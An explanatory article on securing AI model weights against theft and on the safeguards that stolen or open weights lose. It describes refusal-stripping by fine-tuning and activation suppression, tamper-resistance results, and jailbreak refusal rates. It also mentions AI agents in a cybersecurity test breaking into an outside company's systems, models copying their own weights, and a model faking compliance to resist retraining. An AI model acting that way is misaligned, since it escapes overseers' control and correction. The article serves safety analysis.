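# Model weight security as the central safeguard against catastrophic AI misuse

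## Model weights, safeguards and the view that only misuse matters

Model weight security is the protection of an artificial intelligence (AI) model's weights, the numbers it has learned, against unauthorised copying. In most respects it is ordinary information security, like that for source code or customer records, but a copy of the weights is a copy of the model, with all its capabilities. RAND (2024), an American research organisation, calls the weights the crown jewels of an AI company's work. If a model could help someone make a biological weapon or break into a bank's network, whoever copies the weights gets that help too. Many people conclude that securing the weights matters more than any other protection against catastrophic misuse.

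### What weights are, and how a model runs

Today's leading models are neural networks, which are made of layers of simple units. Each unit takes numbers from the previous layer, multiplies each by the strength of the connection it came through, adds up the results and passes a number on. These connection strengths are the weights. During training, the developer's software feeds the network enormous quantities of text and other data, measures its mistakes, and repeatedly adjusts the weights a little to reduce them. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) puts the number of training examples in the billions or trillions. RAND, like most people in the field, uses "weights" loosely for all the learned numbers, including a second kind called biases.

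Besides its weights, a model depends on its architecture, code, training data and the know-how of its developers. The architecture is the plan of the network, meaning how many layers it has and how they connect, and engineers fix it before training starts. RAND points out that it is small enough for an engineer to memorize and take out of the building. The code is the set of programs that train and run the network. The training data for GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, is rumoured to have exceeded 10 terabytes, but developers scrape much of their data from public sources or buy it from dealers, so they seldom have exclusive control of it. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) describes know-how as scattered across code, documents, conversations and people's heads, whereas weights form a discrete digital object that a company can gather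 onto a few secured servers.

All these ingredients, together with expensive computing, produce the weights. RAND gives reported training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, and Bengio and colleagues put the cost of developing a leading system from scratch in the hundreds of millions of dollars. A rival that has the architecture, code and data must still pay that cost unless it also has the weights.

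How big is the file? Developers often keep this to themselves. Anthropic, for one, did not disclose the number of parameters (learned numbers) in its 2026 model Claude Mythos 5, as *Behold Mythos!*, a newsletter article on the release, records. So take an illustrative model with one trillion parameters, each stored in 16 bits. Eight bits make a byte, so each parameter takes 2 bytes and the whole model takes

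10¹² × 2 bytes = 2 × 10¹² bytes = 2 terabytes.

That is the right order of magnitude, since RAND cites an estimate for GPT-4 in the terabytes. That much data is hard to send over a network unnoticed, but it fits on a portable drive.

Running a trained model is called inference. The computer splits the user's text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns them into numbers. It passes these through the model's layers to get a score for every token that might come next. It uses the scores to pick a token, adds it to the text and repeats the process until the answer is complete. The weights stay the same throughout. In 2024 RAND estimated the cost of inference at under half a cent per thousand tokens. Three words make about four tokens, so a 300-word answer cost less than a fifth of a cent, from a model that had cost tens of millions of dollars to train.

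### A dangerous request, step by step

Hardly anyone uses a frontier model (one that matches or exceeds the most capable models of its time) in the bare form just described. Bengio and colleagues distinguish the model, such as GPT-5, from the system, such as ChatGPT, which combines one or more models with an interface, filters and other software. Most protections against misuse are part of the system.

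Suppose someone with an ordinary account asks a hosted service why an experiment with a respiratory virus keeps failing. The person might be a vaccine researcher or someone planning an attack. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which documents the safeguards around a model released that September, gives this sort of troubleshooting as an example of help the company restricts.

How much OpenAI's models will answer depends partly on who is asking. The company gives more latitude to vetted security researchers and life-science organisations through separate access programmes, but this user belongs to neither. If OpenAI has assessed the account as higher risk, it applies a stricter setting that makes the model refuse more kinds of requests. Identity checks can be thin in products that other developers build on OpenAI's models. *Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of providers' controls,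 found that OpenAI recommends *know your customer* checks (the banking term for confirming who one's clients are) to these developers but does not enforce them.

The next safeguard is an input filter, usually a classifier, which is a separate program trained to sort text into categories. On Astra, a fast classifier decides only whether the conversation touches biology, chemistry or cybersecurity. If it does, a slower and more capable monitor takes over. Anthropic screens prompts to Claude Fable 5, its general-release model, in a similar way. Zvi Mowshowitz complained in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that a "sometimes comically" broad range of biological questions sent the user to an older model.

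If the question gets past the filter, the model may still refuse. Developers train models to refuse by having people rate sample answers and adjusting the weights to favour the ones that rate well. They also attack their own models with jailbreaks, which are prompts built to get round a refusal, and train the models to withstand them. On prompts about severe biological misuse, OpenAI gave Astra's answers a safety score of 0.998 out of 1, against 0.943 for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Results under deliberate attack are weaker. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that on a set of cybersecurity jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests and Sol only 59%.

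An output filter applies once the model begins to answer. In higher-risk uses, OpenAI's software monitors Astra's activations, the intermediate numbers the network computes while producing an answer. When their pattern suggests that harmful content is coming, the service stops sending text to the user while a second check examines what the model has produced. The service then resumes the answer or ends it.

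None of this does much about a patient user who splits a project into innocent-looking pieces and spreads them over weeks and several accounts, which OpenAI counts among the threats it must plan for. The remedy is later monitoring, and OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes automated systems that search across conversations for patterns no single exchange would reveal. These searches need stored conversations, and according to Mowshowitz, Anthropic requires Fable users to accept 30 days of data retention. When a search finds abuse, the company can ban the account. OpenAI does not expect each layer to work every time. It thinks a would-be biological attacker needs repeated, tailored help over many steps, so refusals, blocks and bans together hinder the attacker enough to matter.

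### Deployment safeguards and trained-in safeguards

All but one of the protections this request met sit outside the weights. The identity check, the two filters, the later monitoring and the ban are deployment safeguards, which are part of the service around the model and work because the company's own computers run that service. The refusal is a trained-in safeguard. It is part of the 2 terabytes of weights, or "baked into the model parameters", as Bengio and colleagues put it. Deliberate ignorance is also trained in. A developer removes virology papers, for example, from the training data so that the model never learns what is in them. The activation monitor reads the network's inner workings, but it is a separate program and so counts as a deployment safeguard.

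Someone who copies the 2 terabytes of model weights to another machine can run the model without its deployment safeguards. The copy still has the safeguards that were trained into the model, but a competent holder can usually remove them.

Developers rely heavily on safeguards that are separate from the weights and would stay behind if the weights were stolen. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), a paper on monitoring Google's models, calls training the first line of defence but says it is not yet robust enough to prevent all misuse. It reports that separate input and output monitors are now standard on frontier models. Companies also vary the safeguards by customer. In 2026 Anthropic released one model in two configurations. Claude Fable 5 has added blocks on high-risk work in biology and cybersecurity, while Claude Mythos 5 has the relevant safeguards lifted and is available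 to a small number of trusted partners. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the 5.1 versions, published that September, describes the same arrangement. OpenAI has a more permissive arrangement for approved defenders, called Daybreak Blue. Astra completed 2.4% of requests to write a proof-of-concept exploit (a program demonstrating that a software flaw is open to attack) under the standard safeguards and 92% under Daybreak Blue.

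### The misuse-only view

An obedient model carries out the aims of whoever runs it, once any trained refusals are gone. OpenAI already makes something close to this for testing, in the form of "helpful-only" versions of its models, which answer where the public version would refuse. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risk, tried one such version of Astra on six tasks that involved rebuilding biological AI models from published papers, and it reached 83% of the published performance. Testers want these versions because refusals hide what a model can do. On a multiple-choice test of hands-on laboratory knowledge, the ordinary Astra scored 63%. Counting every refusal as a correct answer gives an upper bound of 90%. The experts' consensus answers scored 80%.

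On the misuse-only view, catastrophic AI risk comes from people directing obedient models, not from models with aims of their own. Its proponents worry about biological weapons, large cyberattacks and seizures of power.

For biology, OpenAI plans around a novice who wants to make a known pathogen and an expert who wants to design a new one. It treats Astra as capable of meaningfully helping the novice but not yet the expert. Its cybersecurity scenarios include an exploit that spreads by itself through a widely used system, the disruption of industrial controls, and an intrusion into the international financial system costing billions. Astra already has the relevant ability in cybersecurity. Working without human guidance, it found unknown flaws in a widely used browser and had a working attack after 29 hours. The version it attacked lacked some of the public version's protections, and Astra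 needed another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the public version.

Seizing power differs from other kinds of misuse in how a model would help and in who might try. Anyone who wants to take over a state by force needs soldiers, officials and technicians to cooperate, and some of them may refuse. Obedient models that could do their jobs would remove that obstacle. The people best placed to try may already control a model lawfully.

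The view that only misuse matters has several strengths. Bengio and colleagues report that criminals and state-associated groups already use AI tools in cyber operations, so malicious users already exist. Refusal training moves a model's behaviour in roughly the direction the developer wants, and helpful-only versions largely do as testers ask, as one would expect of a tool. The view also requires no theory of machine motives, only more capable models and a few people who mean harm.

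The rival fear is that training may give models aims nobody intended, and that a capable model would pursue them against everyone's wishes, including its operator's. The two fears are compatible, and many researchers hold both. Bengio and colleagues, whose report drew on more than 100 experts, treat malicious use and loss of control as separate risks. OpenAI guards against both, and strengthened its protections after AI agents in a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of an outside company, Hugging Face. That incident fits poorly with the view that only misuse matters.

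### Leak, theft and release

If the danger depends on who runs the model, it matters how weights pass from one holder to another. Security specialists use the term *exfiltration* for moving data out of the systems meant to contain it. Weights can be exfiltrated in different ways, which people tend to confuse.

In a leak, someone to whom the developer gave access publishes the weights or passes them on. In a theft, someone with no right to the weights copies them, whether a foreign hacker or an employee. A research partner who receives the files under licence and posts them online has leaked them, while a technician who breaks into a server outside her clearance has stolen them. Tighter access controls might have stopped the technician but would not have stopped the partner, who already had access. A model might also copy its own weights to an outside machine, but that possibility belongs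 to the fear of models with their own aims, not to the misuse-only view.

In a release, the developer chooses to publish the model's weights, and anyone can then download and run the resulting open-weight model. People often call such models open source, though most developers keep back the training code and data that the term normally implies. A release is as irreversible as a leak or a theft, because nobody can recall the copies, but the developer can prepare for it. It can filter dangerous material out of the training data. It can also fine-tune the model for harmful purposes to see how far an abuser would get, as OpenAI did with its gpt-oss models in 2025, and cancel the release if the results are bad. A thief takes a model that its developer chose to keep closed, and closed models are on average more capable. RAND observes that securing particular copies of a model has no value once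 the developer has published it, so weight security concerns only the models that developers withhold.

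## The argument for putting weight security first

The argument for ranking weight security above every other protection on a closed model has seven premises. People who accept the conclusion seldom list them all, and most published disagreement is about the last two.

1. The model serves whoever runs it. This is the obedient model of the misuse-only view.
2. The other safeguards do not survive possession of the weights. Removing the trained-in ones can be cheap. Jeffrey Ladish, who directs the research group Palisade, said in a 2024 talk, *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, that his group had stripped the safety training from Meta's Llama 2 for a few hundred dollars.
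3. Possession cannot be undone. By May 2024 RAND counted at least one case, and arguably two, of an irreversible leak of one of the most capable models of its time.
4. Capable actors want the weights and can get them. Chinese hackers took designs for the F-35 fighter and 22 million US personnel records, as Ladish recounts, and an AI company is not obviously a harder target. The record of leaks and espionage at AI companies themselves comes below.
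5. Some holders would cause a catastrophe. Several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because, as Bengio and colleagues report, testing could not rule out meaningful help to novices developing biological weapons. Ladish adds that the people willing to steal a model are unlikely to be the careful ones.
6. No equal substitute is available to them. Someone who can download an equally capable open-weight model, or train one cheaply, has little reason to steal.
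7. Protection is achievable in time. Miles Brundage, in *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer* (2025), argues that it is, at least for a few important models, because the files are huge and almost nobody needs direct access to them. The SL5 Task Force, a group of about 40 people from across the industry, wants to give American laboratories the option of RAND's highest security level within three years, according to one of its leaders in the talk *Security*.

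### What the premises establish

Premises 1 to 5 together imply that weight security is necessary. If they are true and a company leaves its weights exposed, someone who means harm will eventually have an obedient model permanently, and improving the company's filters or account checks will not affect that person. This conclusion depends on all five premises. For instance, if nobody dangerous wanted the weights, a theft would be little more than a commercial loss.

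Premises 6 and 7 determine whether the protection is worth paying for. A company could spend heavily on guarding a model, only for a free download to offer the same dangerous abilities three months later, or for the weights to be stolen anyway. Both premises can be partly true. A substitute may be weaker or arrive late, and defences that stop a criminal gang may not stop an intelligence agency.

None of the seven makes weight security sufficient. Even if a model's weights are perfectly guarded, a customer who gets past the filters can misuse it, and so can the company or government that lawfully holds it. *Implications of the AI Security Gap*, a 2025 post, argues that an intruder could cause a catastrophe through sabotage alone, without stealing anything. RAND's study covers only the theft, copying or mimicry of weights. It leaves out misuse through legitimate interfaces, though it calls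 protection against that important too.

### Where the argument came from

The earliest versions of the argument were mostly about rivalry. In 2022 Ladish, then on Anthropic's security team, and Lennart Heim, a researcher in AI governance, wrote a forum post on what information security could do for the long-term future. They expected states to hack AI developers for a competitive edge, and feared this would push everyone to hurry and leave powerful systems with people less careful than their developers. The post mentions malicious users, but mainly alongside reckless ones. Ladish later recalled that he and one colleague, both part-time, were Anthropic's entire security team when he wrote the post.

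In February 2023, Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, published *What AI companies can do today to help* on his blog, Cold Takes. He urged companies to adopt stronger security than commercial incentives call for, as one of several measures including safety standards, better corporate governance and alignment research (work on making models behave as intended). He pictured a race between cautious and incautious developers, in which a theft could deprive the cautious developers of the time they needed to make their systems safe. His main fear was of models with aims of their own, which an incautious thief would fail to control. *Safeguarding the Safeguards* (2023) similarly presents weight security as one of several ways to limit how many actors can deploy risky systems on their own.

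Karnofsky went further in a podcast interview that 80,000 Hours, a careers charity, republished in *15 expert takes on infosec in the age of AI* (2025). He said that in almost every story he could tell of the future going well, nobody evil steals the weights. He thought this held whichever risk one worried about, so his case rests on misuse, rivalry and misaligned models. If governments licensed frontier developers, he would make security the requirement. The interviewer, Rob Wiblin, objected that even a theft costing a billion dollars would be cheap for a state. Karnofsky replied that difficult operations often fail, that each failure sets the thief back months, and that the developer may have a better model by then. A thief who might get caught also has to weigh the punishment.

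By 2024 misuse had become more central to the argument. In a talk, Ladish put catastrophic misuse first among the consequences of a theft and argued that good alignment would not prevent it. RAND's May 2024 report drew on interviews with 32 experts and gave two reasons for concentrating on weights. First, a thief who has the weights needs only computing power and the model's architecture to abuse them, and might be able to work out the architecture from the weights. Second, weights are easier to protect than the other ingredients, since most people who use a model never need to read the whole file. RAND bases its case on public safety and national security as well as commercial property, and it does not rank weight security above every other safeguard. Its attacker categories and security levels, explained below, gave later writers a common scale.

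Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the boldest version of the argument a month later in *Lock down the labs*, a chapter of his essay series *Situational Awareness*. The chapter is mainly about the United States and China. He most fears a theft just as models become able to do AI research themselves, because China could then immediately automate its own research and erase the American lead. He thinks a lead of one or two years leaves a reasonable margin for making the technology safe, while a lead of one or two months leaves none. He gives misuse only a few sentences, in which he argues that all protective measures are "for naught" if a terrorist or rogue state can steal the model.

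Yet at the time, Aschenbrenner put protecting research methods ahead of protecting weights. He wrote that a stolen GPT-4 would do little for China, whereas the methods behind the next generation were worth as much as a computing cluster ten or more times larger. Brundage disagrees about what a company can realistically defend. He would concentrate on the weights because he expects that guarding most research secrets would cost too much, since a researcher can remember a method and pass it on in a sentence or two.

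Seth Herd's *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?*, posted in August 2024, is the argument in this group most purely about misuse. Herd supposes that researchers can build artificial general intelligence (AGI, a system that can do most of the mental work people do) that reliably follows orders. The first people to have it could try to stop anyone else from getting it, but he thinks that would be risky or bloody. If they don't, obedient systems that can improve themselves spread to more and more people. He compares the result to a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by betraying the others. This one is played only once, and the number of players keeps growing. Whoever attacks first probably wins, and that is likely to be the most vicious player, because better people hesitate.

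A commenter pointed out that if a surprise attack can win, an early holder has the power to stop the spread without too much difficulty. Herd replied that this might work but be so bloody that decent people would put it off. He added after the discussion that the world might survive a handful of such systems under a few governments, though not indefinitely. His scenario hardly depends on theft. Weight security would help keep the number of holders down, but only until someone else built an equivalent system.

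### A small model of the risk

A formula shows how the premises trade off against each other. All the numbers here are invented, and all cover the same fixed period. Let g be the chance that someone causes a catastrophe through guarded access, meaning the ordinary service with its safeguards running. Let t be the chance that someone steals the weights, and u the chance that a theft leads to catastrophe. Let e be the chance of a catastrophe from any other source, such as an open-weight model or a lawful holder. The chance that at least one of these happens is

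R = 1 − (1 − g)(1 − t·u)(1 − e).

Each bracket is the chance that one source does not cause a catastrophe. Their product is the chance that none does, and subtracting it from 1 gives the chance of at least one catastrophe. With g at 2%, t at 20%, u at 25% and e at 1%, that chance is 1 − 0.98 × 0.95 × 0.99, or 7.8%.

| Case | g | t | u | e | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 2% | 20% | 25% | 1% | 7.8% |
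| Guarded access ten times safer | 0.2% | 20% | 25% | 1% | 6.1% |
| Theft half as likely | 2% | 10% | 25% | 1% | 5.4% |
| More risk from other sources | 2% | 20% | 25% | 20% | 25.5% |
| More risk from other sources, theft half as likely | 2% | 10% | 25% | 20% | 23.6% |

In this example, halving the chance of theft reduces the risk more than making the service ten times safer. Even a service that nobody could misuse would leave a risk of about 6%. This result depends on the numbers chosen, since theft initially contributes 5% (20% of 25%) and guarded access only 2%. If those figures were swapped, the money would be better spent on filters.

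The premises correspond to different parts of the formula. Obedience, the loss of safeguards, irreversibility and the existence of malicious holders all raise u. The ability of capable actors to get the weights sets t, and premise 7 concerns how far a defender can lower it. The lack of a substitute keeps e small. If e is 20%, halving t still cuts the total risk by about 2 percentage points, nearly as much as before, but that is now a thirteenth of the total rather than almost a third.

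Multiplying the brackets is valid only if the three sources are independent, meaning that a catastrophe from one makes the others neither more nor less likely. They probably are not, since a country with poor defences against epidemics is exposed to all three. For the starting numbers this hardly changes the total, which must lie between 5%, if the smaller sources cause a catastrophe only when theft does, and 8%, if no two ever cause one together. It matters more for the comparison, because in the 5% case making guarded access safer would not lower the total.

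A bigger difficulty is that attackers adapt. A determined attacker blocked by the filters may try to steal the weights instead. If making the service ten times safer raised t from 20% to 25%, R would fall only to 7.4%, and most of the benefit would be lost. An attacker with a good open-weight model has no need to steal, so a high e may lower t. Someone with guarded access to a model that is good at hacking might even use it to help steal its weights.

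### Three strengths of the claim

People who call weight security the linchpin can mean one of three things, and different evidence would refute each: that every other safeguard depends on it, that it is currently the weakest safeguard, or that it is one safeguard among several.

Aschenbrenner's "for naught" is the precondition claim, which in the formula is strictly true only if t·u equals 1, meaning that theft is certain and certain to end in catastrophe. If theft is certain but u is 25%, making the service ten times safer still lowers R from 27.2% to 25.9%. One safeguard that keeps working after a theft is enough to refute the claim, and there are plausible candidates. For example, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, recommend better screening of orders for synthetic DNA, which would obstruct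 an attacker whichever model gave the advice. The precondition claim is therefore too strong as stated, but it is much easier to defend the narrower claim that the developer's own safeguards do little against someone who already holds the weights.

The weakest-link claim is that theft now contributes more risk than any other route, and that the next dollar does the most good there. The claim is wrong if t·u is smaller than g or e, or if the same money would prevent more harm elsewhere. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) gives the best available ranking of priorities in AI security, based on the views of more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and other fields. A national strategy to deter states from theft and sabotage came first, confidential computing (hardware that protects data even during processing) fourth, and a tamper-proof module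 for weights eighth. This suggests that specialists take theft seriously, but it doesn't settle the claim, because they compared security measures with each other and not with other safeguards such as vaccines.

The weakest-link claim also becomes less plausible as a model ages. Helen Toner (2025), in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, accepts that AI could make massively harmful attacks much easier and that some people will attempt them. She rejects the usual conclusion that the only remedy is to keep dangerous models from most people indefinitely. The best model costs more each year, but the cost of matching any fixed level of ability falls quickly. An ability that once needed a world-class computing cluster can often run on a gaming chip a couple of years later. In the formula, e rises as a model ages, so theft could be the main danger in its first months and a minor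 one two years later.

Toner calls this interval an adaptation buffer. She would use it to prepare defences, and she favours modest delays that lengthen it. Kapoor and Narayanan think that the interval is a few months at most and that relying on a single chokepoint is brittle. In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) also recommend adaptation, because controlling who has AI gets harder as developers multiply. Heim, who co-wrote the 2022 post on security, also co-wrote this paper. In 2023, Karnofsky had doubted that society could adapt to risks as they arose, because he expected AI to advance explosively. If he is right about the pace, a delay of a few months may be too short to prepare defences, but it may also be the only time available.

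The claim that weight security is one layer among several is the hardest to refute, and most critics of the stronger versions could accept it. One way to refute it would be to show that weight security adds nothing because equal capabilities are always available elsewhere at the same time. Brundage doubts that this will ever be true of every model, because some will have cost billions of dollars or been trained on very sensitive data. He also expects that copying a model from its outputs will sometimes fall short of having the weights.

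The other way would be to show that weight security does more harm than good. *Increasing model weight security might incentivize racing*, a short forum post, describes one way this could happen. If the loser of a race to AGI can steal the winner's model, winning is worth less and losing is less bad. Secure weights raise the stakes for both sides, so both have more reason to hurry. The post presents this effect as plausible but not likely. With the invented numbers, the benefit of halving t would be cancelled out if the extra haste raised e from 1% to about 3.5%.

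## What someone who holds stolen weights can do

Premise 2 is that a model's other safeguards do not stop someone who holds its weights. Most of the evidence comes from open-weight models, because anyone who downloads one is in the same technical position as someone who has stolen a model. Safeguards may be easier to remove from a stolen model, because a developer that plans to keep its weights private has less reason to harden them than one that plans to publish them.

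Someone who runs stolen weights immediately escapes the developer's deployment safeguards. In *Guardrails Under Test* (2026), Adam Hadley, director of Tech Against Terrorism, writes that a developer hosting its own model can see who is using it and for what, and can update, restrict or withdraw it. None of this works against a thief, whose requests never reach the developer's computers. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) makes the same point about downloaded models. Someone asking a stolen model about a failed virus experiment would face no identity check, filter or ban, only whatever protection is built into the weights.

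### Why a little training removes refusals

A model acquires most of its knowledge in pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, when it processes hundreds of billions or trillions of tokens. Refusal training comes later and is brief by comparison. It changes how the model responds to a dangerous question but mostly doesn't remove its knowledge of the answer. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the inner workings of models, describes safety training as a "wrapper" over capabilities that are still there. Anyone with the weights can fine-tune the model, which means training it a little further, until it answers again. This takes only a few examples because the model already has the knowledge it needs.

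Someone who holds the weights can also suppress refusals without training. *Fool's Gold* (2026) recounts the discovery that refusal in many models depends on a few patterns in the activations, and that suppressing those patterns suppresses the refusals. Refusal in newer models has turned out to be more complicated.

Removing a model's safety training was cheap from the start. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) collects early results, including one team that undid the safety training of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 for under $200 of computing and another that needed only about a hundred examples. A third team stripped the protections from a closed model through its developer's fine-tuning service, though the developer could still cut off that team's access. According to WBUR's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*, removing guardrails also used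 to take time and deep expertise, but became much more accessible in 2026.

*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), the broadest recent test, applied nine kinds of tampering to 21 open-weight models, all with about 8 billion parameters or fewer, and searched for the settings that worked best on each model. An automatic grader scored answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1 for how compliant, specific and convincing they were. The researchers counted only tampered versions that kept at least 90% of the original model's score on a test of general knowledge and reasoning. Tampering pushed all 21 models above 0.74. Larger models resisted tampering no better in separate early trials, where Llama 3 reached 0.93 at 70 billion parameters and 0.83 at 8 billion under the same kind of attack.

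The 90% condition matters because crude tampering can ruin a model. Without it, one version of Qwen3-8B fell from 59% to 18% on the knowledge test. A model in that state would answer any request, but its answers would be little help to an attacker. The study shows that a thief can remove the refusals without doing that kind of damage, with some trial and error.

OpenAI ran a more demanding test on a more capable model before it released gpt-oss. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, first rewarded the 120-billion-parameter version for complying with unsafe requests. Its refusal rate fell to nearly 0%, and it kept its performance on general benchmarks. Then they tried to make it as dangerous as they could, training it further on biology with a web browser and on hacking exercises. They assumed an adversary with strong technical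 skills and a computing budget of perhaps seven figures. According to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026), gpt-oss is the only frontier open-weight model whose developer is known to have reported such a test before release.

The second stage achieved much less than the first. The retrained model beat OpenAI's closed model o3 by one point on one biology test but did worse on the company's others, and it fell well short of human experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's safety advisers concluded the model had not reached "High" capability, the level at which it could meaningfully help a novice create a known biological threat. So removing refusals is a cheap way to get at the dangerous abilities a model already has, while adding new ones is expensive and may not work.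 That was reassuring for gpt-oss but would be less so for a stolen copy of Astra, which OpenAI already treats as able to give a novice this help.

### Safeguards designed to survive tampering

Developers can try to make safeguards hard for a thief to remove by simulating tampering during training and adjusting the model so that later attempts to retrain it fail. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024) presented one such method, TAR, as the first to withstand rigorous attack. But when Hossain and colleagues attacked a version of Llama 3 that TAR's inventors had published, its worst harmfulness score was only 0.12 below the undefended model's. TAR had also damaged the model before anyone tampered with it, leaving it with a score of about 18% on the knowledge test, compared with about 45% for the undefended model.

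Hossain and colleagues then applied seven defences to three models, and none withstood the full set of attacks while leaving the model useful. A defence called Booster did well against a deliberately weakened attack, cutting one model's score from 0.56 to 0.07, but against the full-strength version the score stayed at 0.82 or higher. Developers often report that their defences withstand thousands or tens of thousands of fine-tuning steps (single adjustments of the weights), but when other teams attack the same defences, the best last several hundred. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) finds that current off-the-shelf safeguards typically fail across the range of possible tampering. *Fool's Gold* explores deceiving whoever removes a model's refusals instead of trying to stop them.

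The other approach is to keep the dangerous material out of the training data. For *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens each. Software searched every document for terms typical of research relevant to biological threats. The strictest filter discarded every document with at least two such terms, which removed 8.4% of the pretraining documents and 9.4% of those in a shorter final stage of training. A milder filter used a classifier in the final stage to keep flagged documents that were harmless. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing used for training.

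The researchers tested the models with questions about dual-use biology, a fairly harmless stand-in for weapons knowledge. The filtered models did much worse than an unfiltered one on these questions and about as well on unrelated subjects. The researchers then fine-tuned the filtered models on biology text for up to 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. The models regained the missing knowledge only slowly, and filtering withstood more than ten times as much of this training as the best safeguards added after pretraining did.

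The filtered models still did well when the researchers gave them the abstract of a scientific paper that contained the answer. O'Brien and colleagues point out that someone who can find the right paper can also read it, so the model may add little. That is less reassuring if the person is a novice who cannot apply what the paper says. Adding a second safeguard, circuit breaking, which scrambles the way a model processes harmful text, blocked this use of the prompt. But no combination of defences stopped an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the text.

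O'Brien and colleagues also didn't think 10,000 steps was much of an obstacle in absolute terms, because anyone able to run a hundred steps can probably run thousands. They expected finding good training data to be harder. The datasets and tests in the benchmark they used had cost over $200,000 to make, and data on real weapons should be harder to assemble. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimate that someone who already had suitable data could reverse the Deep Ignorance safeguard for less than $100.

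Their own experiment used models trained on protein sequences instead of text. Removing viral proteins from the training data made the models worse at predicting how viral proteins behave, and the effect was larger in larger models. Fine-tuning on the removed sequences restored the lost performance for about $80 of computing at most, with a small loss on other proteins. In the largest model, with 3 billion parameters, this took up to 24 × 10¹⁸ arithmetic operations. A common rule of thumb puts the original training at 6 operations per parameter per token, and the model trained on about 315 billion tokens:

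6 × (3 × 10⁹) × (3.15 × 10¹¹) ≈ 5.7 × 10²¹ operations.

Undoing the filter therefore cost at most about 0.4% as much as the original training. For a frontier model that cost $200 million to train, the same share would be about $800,000, which would stop an amateur but not a state. That is a long extrapolation from a small protein model, and the actual share could be higher or lower. Maiwald and colleagues found that it grew with the size of the model. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) also found that filtering works better at larger scale. For the largest models in that study, removing medical text slowed the learning of medicine 7,000-fold, measured in computing.

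Other results are less encouraging. OpenAI filtered hazardous biology out of the training data for gpt-oss and roughly halved several biological datasets. But after Wallace and colleagues removed its refusals, gpt-oss did about as well on biology as o4-mini, a model of similar general ability for which OpenAI had not halved that data, so mild filtering may achieve very little. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (Rosati, Carbo and colleagues, 2026) goes further and argues that the Deep Ignorance models' resistance is an artefact of how their weights happen to encode each model. After a change that took little compute and left the filtered model's answers the same, 293 steps of training brought it to 69.3% on the questions it trained on, against 68.9% for the unfiltered model. On questions held back from training, it reached 54% and the unfiltered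 model 60%. The margins of error are wide, so some of the filtering's effect may have survived.

Data filtering has one advantage against theft that it lacks when a developer publishes the weights. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a provider could keep dual-use knowledge in a separate database and let a filtered model consult it only for trusted users. A thief who copied only the weights would still have to steal the database or rebuild it. Researchers have also found ways to concentrate dangerous knowledge in a small part of the network, which the developer can remove before general release. This helps only if the thief takes the trimmed copy, and the full one may be on a server nearby.

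### Would a well-aligned model refuse the thief?

A more hopeful view is that good alignment would protect a model from misuse no matter who held its weights. A model that had thoroughly absorbed good values would recognise that its user was planning an attack and refuse to help, however the user phrased the request.

A model's values are stored in its weights, which a thief can edit. gpt-oss had gone through OpenAI's latest safety training, but further training still reduced its refusals to nearly zero. Filtering the training data does not solve this problem. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge found in a small share of documents, but not for dispositions such as a willingness to comply with harmful requests. Other researchers trained models on data with toxic and harmful text removed, and those models were not consistently harder to retrain.

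Better alignment training might still make the thief's job harder. But to stop the thief entirely, a model would have to detect that someone was changing its values and prevent the change, perhaps by pretending to comply until training was over. People who worry about models pursuing their own aims consider such resistance one of the most dangerous things a model could do, because it would also stop a developer from correcting a mistake. Nothing in the weights records who is entitled to change them, so a developer that wants to be able to correct its model has to accept that a thief can retrain it too.

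A thief may not even need to retrain the model. Someone who copies a helpful-only test version gets an obedient model from the start. The thief also controls everything the model reads, so they can falsely claim that a request comes from a vaccine laboratory, with no customer record to contradict them.

### What the copy does not include

The weights are useless without the model's architecture, though RAND thought a thief might be able to infer the architecture from the weights. The thief also needs serving software, which divides a large model among many chips and runs it efficiently. Free programs do this for common designs, but engineers would have to adapt them to an unusual one. A copy locked to particular hardware, a defence discussed later, would be even harder to use.

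Skilled staff matter more for changing the model than for running it. Maiwald and colleagues caution that some actors may not currently be able to fine-tune a language model. For their worst case, Wallace and colleagues assumed an adversary with good engineers and the infrastructure for large-scale training, which few terrorist groups have.

The remaining requirement is computing power. The example model from the first section takes up 2 terabytes, and a common type of accelerator (a chip specialised for AI) has 80 gigabytes of memory. Just holding the weights therefore takes

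(2 × 10¹² bytes) ÷ (80 × 10⁹ bytes) = 25 accelerators.

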